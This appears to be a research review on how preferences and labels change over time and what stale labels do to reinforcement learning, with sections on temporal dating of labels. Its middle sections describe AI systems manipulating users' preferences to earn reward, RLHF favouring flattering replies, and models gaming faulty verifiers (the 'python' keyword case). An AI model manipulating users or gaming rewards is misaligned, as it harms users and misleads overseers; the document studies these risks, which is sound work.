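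The effect was clearer in the 153 people who were least stable on both measures. For them, a model trained on one session usually made more mistakes as time passed. A Bradley-Terry model's error rate was also 16 percentage points higher for them than for the most stable group.

These results cover days, while a company may keep preference data for years. The participants were also laypeople judging invented patients.

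For replies from a language model, there is a smaller test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). When people repeated 75 comparisons in a second session, they preferred the same reply in 68.0% of them. This looks like a lot of change, but it doesn't require anyone to have changed their opinion. If a person picks the reply they like better with probability $p$ each time, the chance that two choices agree is

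$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

People who always preferred the same reply, but chose the other one a fifth of the time ($p = 0.8$), would make the same choice twice with probability 0.68, which matches the observed result. Choices that people had marked "much better" were repeated more often (73.9%) than those marked "slightly better" (58.6%).

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such reversals in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models. They found 44 cases in which one person had given the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 25 of these, they judged that the person had no real opinion. For example, one rater scored "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. Four looked like mistakes, and only one seemed to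 reflect a real but unsettled opinion. The classification relies on the researchers' judgement, but it suggests that a developer who treated every reversal as drift would mostly be tracking noise.

A change of raters can also look like a change of opinion. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If a company hired more careful raters next year, its data could appear to drift even if nobody had changed their mind.

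### Old judgements that still hold

Discounting by age reduces the weight of every old choice, including those that people would make again today. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 equal steps, the amount of data left for averaging out noise is equivalent to

$$\frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2} \approx 39 \text{ steps}$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of step $t$. If no preferences have changed, the developer has given up the benefit of about 61% of the data. Son and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy in their test without drift, but a company with few choices on a rare subject might.

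NS-DPO also discounts all older preference data at the same rate, set by $\gamma$. Tastes in formatting may change within months, while most people's dislike of being lied to probably won't. A value of $\gamma$ that suits formatting would throw away good evidence about lying. When a company changes a written policy, it can look for the labels that depended on the old wording, but a gradual change in taste leaves no written record to guide that search.

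Some researchers would avoid choosing a rate. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that takes a small set of recent choices as input and adjusts its scores to match, without retraining. This model could adapt quickly when preferences change, but someone still has to decide whose choices to use.

A later preference may be no better than an earlier one, and this is the hardest objection to answer with a better formula. In the kidney study, many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. If they had worked out what mattered to them, a model should follow their later answers, but if they were tired, the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right from the choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

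### Which version of a person should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it goes against her original instruction, and if it refuses, it overrides what she wants now.

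The problem gets harder when the assistant can affect what Alice wants. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction could learn that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied, although her earlier self would have been appalled.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues write the reward as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ now stands for a person's state of mind, including their beliefs and preferences. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, and the same action can earn different rewards under different values of $\theta$.

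In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100. If the system does nothing, the reward is 0. Suppose that developers train the system on Bob's feelings at each moment. Over $H$ steps, constantly showing him conspiracy theories earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

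This is positive whenever $H$ is more than 2, so the best strategy is to convert him.

Grading everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him, and will try to revive his interest if he loses it. Collecting new preferences may not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same.

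Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and find a problem with each:

| Rule | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Allows any influence the person later approves of |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock in early preferences |
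| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping someone improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the AI leaves their development alone | May allow the AI to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
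| ParetoUD | All of them, with none worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Ordinary RLHF has been compared to the final-reward rule, since raters judge a reply after reading it. A reply that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore earn a higher score than an honest one.

Son and colleagues place NS-DPO between two of these rules. NS-DPO treats present preferences as the correct ones, as the privileged-reward rule does. But the model stays fixed after training, so it will follow future users' past preferences, as under the initial-reward rule.

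### When a model shapes the preferences it learns from

Experiments suggest that conversations with AI models can change people's values, though how long the changes last is unclear. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 200 Americans, talking to a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards their own interests, even though the model had instructions not to argue for any value or recommend a decision. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report lasting effects in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*.

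If models learn from people whom earlier models have influenced, they could entrench today's views. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how this might work. A user tells a model what they believe, the model learns from many such users and repeats the belief, and each user takes this as independent confirmation. In their mathematical version, one AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's a weight of $\lambda_2$. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

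$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. But people may trust an answer less when it pools many opinions, which would make the condition harder to meet. Moral preferences also differ from an unknown number because they may have no agreed true value.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic such as population decline. An AI "authority" read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. On each of four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme. The copies were told how far to trust the authority, so the simulation assumed part of what it was meant to test.

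The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, and measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. An analysis of the most active users found a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and could not rule out other causes. Less varied messages also don't prove that anybody's values have become harder to change.

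If the loop exists, discounting by age could strengthen it. The choices people made before they started using AI models are the only ones those models can't have influenced, and they are also the oldest. With $\gamma = 0.95$, these choices lose 90% of their weight in 45 steps.

### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead propose responding to entrenchment by teaching models how moral views have changed in the past. They collected 38 GB of text from the 13th to the 21st century and used it to train two language models for each century, 18 in all, to stand in for people of the time. They summarize each model's answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews as a profile with 19 dimensions.

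A training method then has to handle one century after another. The three tasks are to keep up with each century's values, get close to later values before they arrive, and influence the simulated people without holding back their moral development. Some methods trained on the current century's preferences, while others extended past trends and trained on the predicted preferences.

| Task | Best score, training on current preferences | Best score, training on predicted preferences |
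|---|---|---|
| Keeping up | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Anticipating later values | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Influencing people | 38.65 | 38.96 |

The best scores differed by only about 1%, so forecasting had no clear advantage, even on the task designed to reward it. The choice of training algorithm often mattered more. With RLHF, the best forecasting method beat the best method without forecasts by 29.5 to 23.3 on the second task, but some forecasting runs damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. The researchers describe the results as exploratory.

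The historical models are also imperfect substitutes for people. Nearly all the text is in English, and the models reproduced known trends in values only to a limited extent.

The last two tasks measure progress by how close a model or its users come to the values of later centuries, so a later view scores higher whether or not it is an improvement. But in the same collection of texts, the emphasis on religion rises until the 16th century and then falls steeply. A model that extended the trend in 1550 would have predicted the wrong direction, and the texts can't show whether the rise or the fall was progress.

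## What does training on expired labels do to a model?

An expired label trains a model towards the answer that used to be correct, as long as the model gives that answer in some of its attempts. If it never does, the label has no direct effect.

It is less certain how much a partly expired set of labels harms a model as a whole. Models can learn despite a lot of random error in their labels, but expired labels are wrong on the same questions every time, and each one rewards a particular wrong answer. In the most similar experiments, wrong labels reduced accuracy by up to 13.5 percentage points, but most of those labels had been wrong from the start.

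### Eight attempts at one question

GRPO turns the rewards for a group of $G$ attempts into advantages. The advantage of attempt $i$, which had reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Programs add a tiny number to the bottom of the fraction so that they never divide by zero. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

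Suppose a model is asked eight times to name the most populous country, and it answers India six times and China twice. If the stored answer is still China, the rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.433. Each India answer then has an advantage of $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$ and each China answer has $(1-0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, whereas correcting the label to India would reverse both signs.

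| Stored answer | Attempts | Advantage of India | Advantage of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (expired) | 6 India, 2 China | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| India (current) | 6 India, 2 China | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| China (expired) | 7 India, 1 China | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| China (expired) | 8 India | 0 | None given |

In the last row every advantage is zero, so the label has no effect. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops such groups altogether.

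The third row shows that training reinforces each attempt that gives the old answer more strongly when such attempts are rare. If a share $p$ of the attempts give the old answer, each of them has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$.

One old answer in a group is enough for the expired label to have an effect. A model that outputs "China" 5% of the time will produce it at least once in 34% of groups of eight and 56% of groups of 16. At 1%, the figures are 8% and 15%. Larger groups therefore make an expired label more likely to affect a model that nearly always answers correctly.

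### Random errors mostly slow learning

Most research on faulty rewards assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at random. Let $r$ be the reward that an output deserves, 0 or 1, and $\tilde r$ the reward it gets. If $\rho_0$ is the false positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false negative rate, then the expected observed reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r$$

With both rates at 20%, correct outputs earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones earn 0.2. The gap between them, $J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct outputs still earn more.

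Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does under GRPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below zero. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with artificial errors, its accuracy rose or fell as the equation predicted.

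In this theory, random errors change how long learning takes but not where it ends. Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can still mean a lower score. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J = 0.3$ in these experiments, the score was 14.6 for the mix of errors with more false positives and 16.0 for the other mix, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point, reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, and reversing 40% lowered it by much more. The smaller losses are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

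Reversing a whole group does so little harm because it changes each reward from $r_i$ to $1-r_i$, which flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)A_i$. At $q = 0.2$, the average still pushes the model in the right direction, at 60% of full strength.

Errors within a group seem to do more damage than errors that reverse a whole group. The best score was 0.900 with clean rewards, 0.891 with 10% of whole groups reversed, and 0.854 with 10% of individual test results reversed, though some of these settings had only two runs. Replacing the tests with a weak AI judge did even more harm. The best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

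Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model and the training settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, close to its 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study they cite, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, with a training set-up that left out one of GRPO's usual safeguards.

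### The same questions, wrong every time

Plesner and colleagues made a new choice of which groups to reverse each time a problem came up, so mistakes on one pass tended to cancel out on others. If training goes through a question set five times and reverses 10% of groups at random on each pass, fewer than 1% of the questions will get reversed rewards on three or more passes. If 10% of the labels have expired instead, the questions with those labels get wrong rewards on all five passes.

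On a single expired question, the current answer never earns a reward, so $\rho_1 = 1$ and $J = -\rho_0$. This can't be positive. Its exact value depends on how many of the model's wrong answers match the old label. Other kinds of expiry give different values:

| What has gone out of date | Correct outputs rewarded | Wrong outputs rewarded | $J$ | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test suite that now fails every program | 0% | 0% | 0 | None |
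| A test suite that now fails half of correct programs | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | Slower learning |
| A fact, when half of the wrong answers are the old one | 0% | 50% | −0.5 | The old answer spreads |
| A fact, when all the wrong answers are the old one | 0% | 100% | −1 | The old answer spreads fastest |

In the last row, the old answer spreads as fast as the current one would have if the label were right, because the equation is the same with the two answers swapped. An old answer that the model gives 1% of the time at the start takes about eight and a half times as long to reach 50% as one that it gives 25% of the time.

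Error rates averaged over a whole question set hide the harm done by expired labels. Suppose 10% of the labels have expired, the model is about equally accurate on every question, and its only wrong answers to the expired questions match the old labels. Across the whole set, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are both about 0.1, so $J$ is about 0.8, and the theory for random errors predicts slightly slower learning. But on the expired questions $J$ is −1, and the model learns the wrong answer.

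Correcting the rewards with average error rates doesn't help either. Rearranging the noise formula gives an estimate of the reward an output deserved:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

With both rates at 0.1, an attempt that answers China gets 1.125 and one that answers India gets −0.125, so the gap in favour of the wrong answer grows from 1 to 1.25. The formula works for random errors because most rewards for any given answer are right, but for an expired question none of them are.

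The experiment by Lv and colleagues is closer to label expiry, since it reversed the rewards for whole questions. But when a question's rewards are reversed, every wrong answer earns 1, so training reinforces many different mistakes instead of concentrating on one, as it would with an expired label.

### Wrong answers the model already prefers

The best analogy so far for expired labels is wrong labels that match a model's own mistakes, because a model and a label that are equally out of date will often agree.

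Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems labeled with wrong answers that the same model had produced. Earlier researchers using this data had reported that training on only wrong answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct and removed those problems, leaving 12,769.

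Training on the remaining wrong answers gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, depending on the test. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were.

The model earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong labels as from the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its responses also became less varied. Given several tries at each problem, it solved fewer than before training. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. A developer watching only the training reward would have thought the run with wrong labels was going better.

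With half the labels wrong, five modified versions of GRPO all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels. One of them corrects for noisy rewards, and it fell short even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate.

Training on data with human mistakes led to similar losses. In a set of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 372 were corrected. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than on the original.

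Expired facts are only partly comparable to wrong mathematics answers. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually comes with faulty reasoning, and rewarding that reasoning can make the model worse at other problems. A model that answers China has recalled one outdated fact, and rewarding it may do little harm elsewhere. The loss in general ability could therefore be much smaller than 1.5 points for every 10% of labels, even if the model learns each outdated fact thoroughly.

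### Can a model learn a general habit from old labels?

The damage would be wider if a model learned a habit that earns rewards on many expired questions, such as answering from memory when it should search. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied how such habits develop by training models on sums with decimals and building specific faults into the verifier.

In one run, the verifier accepted any response that contained the word "python", whether or not its arithmetic was right. The model started writing code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a faultless verifier. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model learned to begin with that word but mostly kept doing the arithmetic.

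To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how responses with a given feature compare with the average response when a perfect verifier grades them. For a feature $t$ that appears in a set of responses $S_t$, the conditional advantage is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where $A^*$ is the advantage under correct rewards. A common feature with a negative value tended to cause collapse, and one with a positive value caused a plateau. Rare features with a negative value usually faded away.

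By this reasoning, the risk from answering from memory depends on how often the model already does it and how often those answers are right. If most questions in a set are about stable facts, memory will often be right, so the model could come to rely on it more without much effect on the overall score. The harm would appear later, on questions about recent events. This is a prediction, since Egashira and colleagues did not test facts or search.

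Another of their results may apply to numbers that only go up, such as championships won. Accuracy levelled off early when the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. Accepting only those on one side let through fewer wrong answers but gave worse results, especially for one of the two models. Expired counts are nearly always too low, so training on many of them might push a model towards low numbers. The comparison is loose, because a stored count accepts only one number, while the faulty verifier accepted a range.

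False negatives alone did less harm. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. If a cache rejects valid patches, a coding model might similarly learn to choose only the library versions in the cache.

An overall score can also miss damage confined to a few tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with MBPP test suites that accept some incorrect programs. Accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of reward going to incorrect programs did not grow. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on tasks that a check before training could have identified. Likewise, a model that had learned a few dozen outdated facts would score almost the same on a test with thousands of questions.

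### Did old answers make Search-R1 collapse?

*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes a failed training run to poor training data, including outdated labels. Search-R1's reward rose at first, then collapsed after about 160 steps. The researchers had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, check the training questions, and it flagged 20.64% of them as faulty. The largest category of fault was time sensitivity, at 12.75%.

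The 12.75% figure is the share of questions whose answers can change, although the paper's discussion describes these as questions whose stored answers no longer match the world. The checking model had to answer "does the answer change over time?", with the current chief executive of Apple given as an example. It did not have to find today's answer or compare it with the stored one. If its classification is right, the share of answers that have changed must be lower.

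One of Search-R1's two training sets is Natural Questions. Jiang and colleagues found that about 10% of the questions they checked there were time-sensitive, which is close to the 12.75% in *SearchGym*. At least 35% of those time-sensitive questions had a stored answer that differed from the web. Applying that rate to the 12.75% suggests that roughly 4.5% of Search-R1's training questions have such an answer, though the rate could be different for HotpotQA, the other training set.

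Some of the labels had clearly expired by the time of the audit. The stored answer for the world rank of India's economy was seventh, but Zhang and colleagues give the current rank as fourth. For the number of conference titles won by the University of Georgia's American football team, the stored answer was 13, but the total had since reached 16.

Even these labels may not have misled Search-R1 much, because it searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web, and both question sets date from about that time. An agent that looks up India's rank there could well find "seventh" and earn its reward. The label and the documents are out of date together, so the reward can still be right for the task of finding an answer in that collection. A conflict arises mainly when the model answers from its own more recent knowledge, or when a page lists several years and the question doesn't specify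 one.

Zhang and colleagues compared Search-R1 with an agent that they trained in an invented world. They generated about 3,600 documents on fictional people, companies and places, and more than 41,000 questions that those documents answer. The new agent's reward rose steadily. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of label age, because much else differed:

- The questions and documents were new, and the curve for Search-R1 came from its developers' public logs.
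- The reward was word overlap, while Search-R1 used exact matching.
- The new agent could choose which pages to open. Removing that ability lowered its average score from 52.1% to 47.0%.
- Training moved from easy questions to hard ones. Mixing them from the start also lowered the score to 47.0%.

The choice of algorithm seems to matter too. Search-R1 has versions trained with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, the PPO version averaged 52.6% on seven question sets, and the GRPO version averaged 39.7%. Outdated labels can't explain that gap if both versions trained on the same questions.

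Zhang and colleagues also used some old material with the new agent. They gave it 200 further training steps on data derived from existing question sets, with a local copy of Wikipedia to search, then tested it partly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using the stored answers. Their results show that training in an invented world can produce a good search agent, but not that expired labels caused the collapse.

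### Changing only the labels

A fair test would change only the labels and keep the questions, model and algorithm the same. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) did this with MedCalc-Bench, where each question gives a patient's notes and asks for a medical score, such as a measure of bleeding risk. To produce the stored answers, GPT-4 had extracted the facts from the notes and a program had calculated the score.

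Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer five times without seeing the original. They usually accepted a new label only if at least four of the five runs agreed, which gave them labels for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 had no computable answer. So at least 27% of the test questions likely had a wrong label or no computable answer.

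Doctors then worked out the answers to 50 questions where the two labels disagreed most. The new labels matched the doctors' answers 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the original labels.

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy using the original labels and the other using the recomputed ones. Both started at 28% accuracy on the doctors' 50 questions. Late in training, the copy with recomputed labels averaged 51.9%, 13.5 points higher than the 38.4% averaged by the copy with the original labels.

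The original labels slowed the model's progress without making it collapse. The 13.5-point gain is larger than the typical effect because the 50 questions were those where the labels differed most. Across all 887 questions the gain was 8.7 points, but the grading used labels from the same process that had produced the new training labels. On related medical tests the gain was about 1 point. The experiment involved one small model, and a single doctor answered each of the 50 questions.

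Most of the errors were unrelated to the passage of time. Ye and colleagues describe three common kinds: facts that GPT-4 had misread, mistakes in the scoring program, and questions that the notes didn't contain enough information to answer. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program counted part of a coma score twice.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found the same pattern in a separate check of the 55 calculators. Most of the more than 20 errors were ordinary bugs. In one score, for example, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that no patient got the points for the condition. At least two of the fixes brought in newer medical standards. One replaced a formula for liver disease with a later version, MELD 3.0, and the other raised the conversion factor for fentanyl patches from 0.13 to 2.4, following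 US guidance from 2022.

The experiment is still informative about expired standards, because a revised formula would affect labels much as a bug in the scoring program does. Every label that depends on the calculator would be wrong at once, and a model could learn the old formula from those labels. But even the fentanyl labels had not expired in the strict sense, because they were already out of date when MedCalc-Bench's developers made them. The benchmark came out in 2024, two years after the guidance changed.

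## How can a label record the period for which it holds?

A label can carry dates that show when its answer was true and when somebody last checked it. A grader can then compare each response with the answer for the right date, and skip the question if no checked answer covers that date.

Getting models to use dates is harder. Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 language models on the new map, and 20 of them knew about the reform. When asked about old addresses without a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question raised that share, in some cases to 100%. Putting today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, often did little.

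### Two kinds of time

*The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines valid time as the time when a fact is true in the world, and transaction time as the time when the database holds the fact as current. People usually enter valid times, which can be in the future, as with a law that takes effect next year. The software records transaction times, which can't be in the future and which nobody can change afterwards.

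Suppose a developer records in May 2018 that China is the most populous country, with no end date, and finds out on 10 July 2025 that the answer has expired. A database that tracks both when a fact holds and when it was recorded keeps the old entry and adds two new ones. The entry dates are invented.

| Answer | Valid from | Valid to | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Before 2016 | Open | 1 May 2018 | 10 July 2025 |
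| China | Before 2016 | 1 January 2023 | 10 July 2025 | Not yet |
| India | 1 July 2023 | Open | 10 July 2025 | Not yet |

No answer covers the first half of 2023, because the United Nations' date of April was only approximate.

The valid times show that China stopped being a safe answer in 2023, and the transaction times show that the dataset still listed China as current until July 2025. Any training run between those dates that included questions about the present may have rewarded the wrong answer, so the developer knows which models to test.

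The developer can use the same history to tell expired labels from those that were wrong from the start. If China had never been correct, the developer would have replaced the first row without adding the second, and no current row would give China as the answer for any period.

Each "valid to" date is the first day the answer no longer holds. The wiki for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, describes this as the usual convention, because one row can end on the day the next begins. Tim Cook's row as chief executive of Apple would end on 1 September 2026, and John Ternus's would start that day, with no gap or overlap.

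### A full record

The complete entry for India might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which country has the largest population? |
| Answer | India |
| Valid from | 1 July 2023 |
| Valid to | Open |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |
| Source | United Nations population estimates, with a saved copy |
| Version of the standard | UN definitions, with "China" meaning mainland China |
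| Entered | 10 July 2025 |
| Replaced | Not yet |

"Open" means that nobody has entered an end date, which isn't evidence that the answer is still right. In the test on internet standards, AI judges mistakenly treated it as evidence. The "last checked" date shows how far the developer can trust an open entry.

Even a question about population depends on a standard, since someone has to decide which territories belong to a country. For preference data, the field for the standard would give the edition of the guidelines that raters followed. A label about a law may also need the date of the events in the question, because the rules in force at that time can still apply to them.

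A developer who can't date every label can at least date the whole set. Phan and Nguyen named the first version of their 7,995 questions "2025-07-01", and "now" in a question means that day. Three provinces have since become centrally run cities, so the stored answers to four questions are correct only for the version date. Phan and Nguyen plan to build later versions from the official sources of the time, leave released versions unchanged and list corrections in a changelog. A single date takes little work to add, but it doesn't show when each answer became true.

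### Stamping the environment of a coding task

The record for a coding task also needs the digest of the container image. It would help to record two periods, one for when the tests give correct verdicts in that image and another for when its library versions were current. A developer could then tell which tasks need a version number in the prompt.

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that stamps saved machine-learning models in a similar way. The tool stores a digest of the model file, the Python version and the versions of selected packages, then compares them with the current ones before loading the model. In 14 controlled tests, it flagged changes to relevant packages and ignored changes to unrelated ones. Checking a 1 GiB file took about 3.3 seconds.

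A stamp can reveal that a package has changed, but not whether the change broke anything. Even a matching stamp doesn't prove that the model works, and someone who can replace both the file and an unprotected stamp can make them match. The record should identify the host machine's kernel separately, because a container's digest doesn't cover it and the kernel broke one of Poolside's tasks.

### A reward rule that uses dates

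Let $d$ be the as-of date of a question. If the question doesn't give one, $d$ is the day on which the model answers. A label with answer $y_\ell$, valid from $a$ to $b$ and last checked on $c$, covers that date if

$$a \le d < b \quad\text{and}\quad d \le c$$

An open end date counts as $b=\infty$. The reward for response $y$, using only entries that nobody has replaced, is

$$r(y,d)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if a label covers } d \text{ and } y \text{ matches } y_\ell\\ 0 & \text{if a label covers } d \text{ and } y \text{ does not match}\\ \text{no signal} & \text{if no label covers } d\end{cases}$$

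The population records give these results:

| As-of date | Label that covers it | Reward for China | Reward for India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2018 | China | 1 | 0 |
| 1 December 2026 (the present) | India | 0 | 1 |
| 1 March 2027 (after the last check) | None | No signal | No signal |

India will probably still have the largest population in March 2027, but nobody has checked yet.

"No signal" means the program drops the question. Giving every attempt a 0 would have much the same effect under GRPO, but PPO compares each reward with an expected one, so a 0 could penalize correct answers.

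Strictly, a label checked on 1 December can't grade a question about 2 December. A developer could allow a few days' grace, depending on how often the answer changes. At the rate estimated earlier for TriviaQA's time-sensitive answers, about 0.06 changes a year, the chance of a change within 30 days is

$$1-e^{-0.06\times 30/365}\approx 0.5\%$$

This is an average, so it would be far too optimistic for a label such as this month's inflation rate.

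### Dating the question or only the label

A developer can avoid the grace period by putting the date in the question, as GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, sometimes does. The answer then stays valid unless researchers revise the historical figures. Training on questions such as "As of June 2018, which country had the largest population?" teaches a model to recall what was true in a given period, but not what is true today or that it may need to check.

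The other choice is to leave the question undated, as most users would, and date only the label. This can teach a model to take the present into account if it has some way to learn about it, such as a search tool or a date in its instructions. Without one, the prompt stays the same every year while the correct answer changes, so the model can only memorise the answer that was rewarded during training, which may be wrong by the time people use the model.

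Pairs of dated questions can test whether a model uses the date. If one question is about the world's most populous country in 2018 and the other is about the most populous in 2025, a model that always answers India earns a reward only on the second.

### Early models with a date as input

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained models to take the date into account. They added a prefix such as "year: 2014" to sentences from news articles published between 2010 and 2018, and trained a version of Google's T5 model to fill in missing names. They tested, for example, whether models could name the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for, which was Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019.

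The model trained with dates scored 29.6 out of 100 on word overlap for the years in its training data, compared with 28.1 for a model trained on the same text without dates. For 2019 and 2020, which neither model had seen, the model with dates scored 22.2 and the other scored 19.8. These gains were small, but the dates also reduced the training needed for updates. With a thirtieth of the training steps, the model with dates learned from new articles about as well as one retrained from scratch, without losing older facts.

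*TiMoE* (2025) builds the date into the model's structure by training different parts of the model on text from different periods. To answer as of a given date, it switches off the parts trained on later text. The best versions were about 3% more accurate than similarly sized models on questions about changing facts.

### Do today's models use the dates they receive?

A model can store a new fact and still favor the old one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. Among the changes for which a model could produce the newer name, it still favored the older name in 4% to 10%. Adding a one-line date prefix recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases. That rate is somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a case only if a dated question had already produced the newer name.

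Phan and Nguyen compared different places to put the date. They asked models which province each of 80 old wards (local districts) now belongs to, without naming the old province. The models they tested varied between rows.

| Where the date appeared | Reasoning | Answers that gave only the old province |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt ("today is") | Off | 68–100% for ten of 12 models |
| Earlier message or tool result | Off | 69–99% |
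| Question ("as of") | Off | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for the other |
| Question ("as of") | On | 0% for seven of eight models, 31% for the other |

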